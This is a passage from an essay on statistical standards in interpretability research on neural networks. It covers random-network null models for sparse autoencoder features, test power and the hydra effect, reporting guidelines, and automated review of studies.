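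5. Compare the result with explicit null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what it assumes and which alternatives remain.

For the citation latent, the second step might show that switching it off removes only a third of the full citations, leaving most of the behaviour unexplained. Méloux and colleagues want authors to follow these steps literally, but they don't expect every paper to use their mathematical notation.

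Random networks compute something, so a method that describes them correctly has not failed. Heap and colleagues accept this and suggest that SAEs may be faithfully interpreting a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of the text. This is a good reply to the claim that their results prove SAEs are broken, but it doesn't show that training produced a feature, since the random network produced one without training. It also suggests that one kind of claim needs no comparison with an untrained network. If a researcher says only that a latent is active on legal citations, its score on new passages is enough.

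Random weights may also be too easy to beat. Méloux and colleagues themselves call correcting such artefacts a low bar. The researcher should then use a harder null model, such as the trained network with one random block. Sometimes no random baseline is relevant. For example, the neurons that detect harmful text should be compared with keyword searches. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting each task with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and designing new ones only if these fail.

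Requiring a test for every idea would slow down exploration, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that aims to generate hypotheses. Nanda considers a lack of creativity the main way to fail at that stage. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests setting a time limit on curiosity-driven work and then validating the result on a concrete task. The exemption should end when a researcher presents an idea as a finding. A paper that shows five striking latents as typical of an SAE makes a claim about that SAE, so readers need to know how many latents the researchers examined to find them.

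A successful intervention is better evidence that a network uses something than any comparison of scores, but it needs a baseline too. When Korznikov and colleagues edited facts in a language model, an SAE with directions kept near their random starting points did as well as a fully trained one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a component matters and identifying what it does, and recommend predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. If the citation latent controls only the format, switching it off should remove "347 U.S. 483" but leave the model able to say that the court decided the case in 1954.

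A successful prediction can make random draws unnecessary. Suppose a researcher predicts which 10 of 20 new questions will get a full citation, and is right about all of them. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 questions from 20, so luck is not a plausible explanation. A boring explanation might still be plausible, for example if those ten questions were the only ones that mentioned a court. The researcher would then need to test new questions for which the boring explanation and the researcher's own lead to different predictions.

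Some people think the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics, and for some errors this is true. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical audit of a study on a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study's results replicate, but it measures success only by the probability of the label "urgent". Suppose patching a component raises this probability from 20% to 30%, and that of "non-urgent" from 10% to 30%. By the study's measure, the patch would count as a gain, although the model favoured "urgent" two to one before it and has no preference after. Comparing the component with random ones on the same measure might not reveal the problem.

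But Méloux and colleagues point out that many of the better methods, including limits on the capacity of probes, are themselves statistical remedies. A new method also needs a comparison to show that it is better.

The compute required is a reasonable objection to some baselines but not to most. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, rotating activations, randomising one block and shuffling labels each take a single forward pass (one run of the model) or less, and 20 draws can be enough. Training the 59 SAEs in the citation example would take about a month on one GPU, since Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train each of theirs. A researcher without that much GPU time could train three and report their scores without a p-value, or drop the claim about training and keep the other two.

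### When a real feature fails the test

Requiring baselines will also lead researchers to reject some real features. This can happen, for example, when the null model keeps the feature, as random networks keep much of the information about parts of speech. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding a task where a linear probe cannot read the answer from the tokens. For legal citations, the task could be to determine whether the writer cites a case to agree with it or to criticise it. The citation looks the same either way, so the network would have to use the surrounding argument.

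A test with too few draws may be unable to find anything. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) gives an example with only six comparisons for each prompt. The smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or about 0.14, so no prompt can pass at the usual thresholds. The citation example has a milder version of this problem. If the trained network's detector were better than 99% of those from random networks, the chance that it would beat all 59 would be

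0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.55

and the test would miss it nearly half the time. With 299 draws it would pass 82% of the time, but training that many SAEs on one GPU would take five months.

A latent can also carry signal and still fail the test. Enkhbayar concludes that the 75% of latents that did not pass represent noise or spurious correlations, but the test cannot show this. If two latents both track positive sentiment, neither gives the classifier much information beyond what the other provides, and both may fail. The study also kept only the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 latents with the highest average activation, which Enkhbayar acknowledges may miss rare but important features. A latent for legal citations would probably have been excluded, since it would be inactive on nearly all film reviews.

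Interventions can miss real effects because other components compensate for the disabled one, which is called the hydra effect. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. A researcher who saw only the recovered birds might conclude that the region has nothing to do with singing. The brief silencing doesn't prove that the region is involved, however, because it also disrupts other regions. If switching off the citation latent has no effect, the researcher could check whether later layers compensate, or raise the latent's activation instead.

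Researchers can measure how often a test misses a real effect by planting a signal. They could slightly raise the activation of a latent unrelated to citations on the citation passages, then count how often the test detects the increase. If it misses half of the increases large enough to matter, a failure on the real latent is only weak evidence that the latent doesn't respond to citations. Reporting a range instead of only a pass or fail also helps. An estimate that training improves a score by between 0 and 0.02 rules out a large benefit, but a range from −0.10 to 0.15 does not rule one out.

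### What authors and reviewers ask for

In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed making random baselines standard practice, but the field has not adopted a common rule. Heap and colleagues presented their case at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. Korznikov and colleagues offered their partly random SAEs as a reusable protocol for evaluating new SAEs. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues still found no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach to checking interpretability research.

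Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared directly. To help reviewers catch such problems, Lan and colleagues propose guidelines that the community can revise. Under one draft guideline, researchers would run their method on null baselines, such as random models or scrambled labels, and verify that the results get worse.

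That wording is too simple, because results should get worse only if the null model destroys what the claim is about. For example, a correct saliency map of a handwritten digit may look much the same for a random network. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set minimal requirements, but they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Their precedents include MIAME, a 2001 standard that lists the minimum information biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

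A reporting rule would be easier to defend than a rule that every finding must beat an untrained network. Authors would name the boring explanation they consider most likely, say which null model tests it, and either give the result or explain why they did not run the test. They could choose a baseline that suits the claim, and readers could see when they had chosen one that was easy to beat.

Software may take over some of this checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that uses a checklist to examine a study's code and results as well as its write-up. On 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents, it raised 51 issues that human reviewers had overlooked. An automated reviewer with access to the code could also run the null models that need less compute. But it needs its own baseline, because a reviewer that finds problems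 in everything would also find many that people had missed. One could give it studies that experts have already checked thoroughly and count how many problems it reports.
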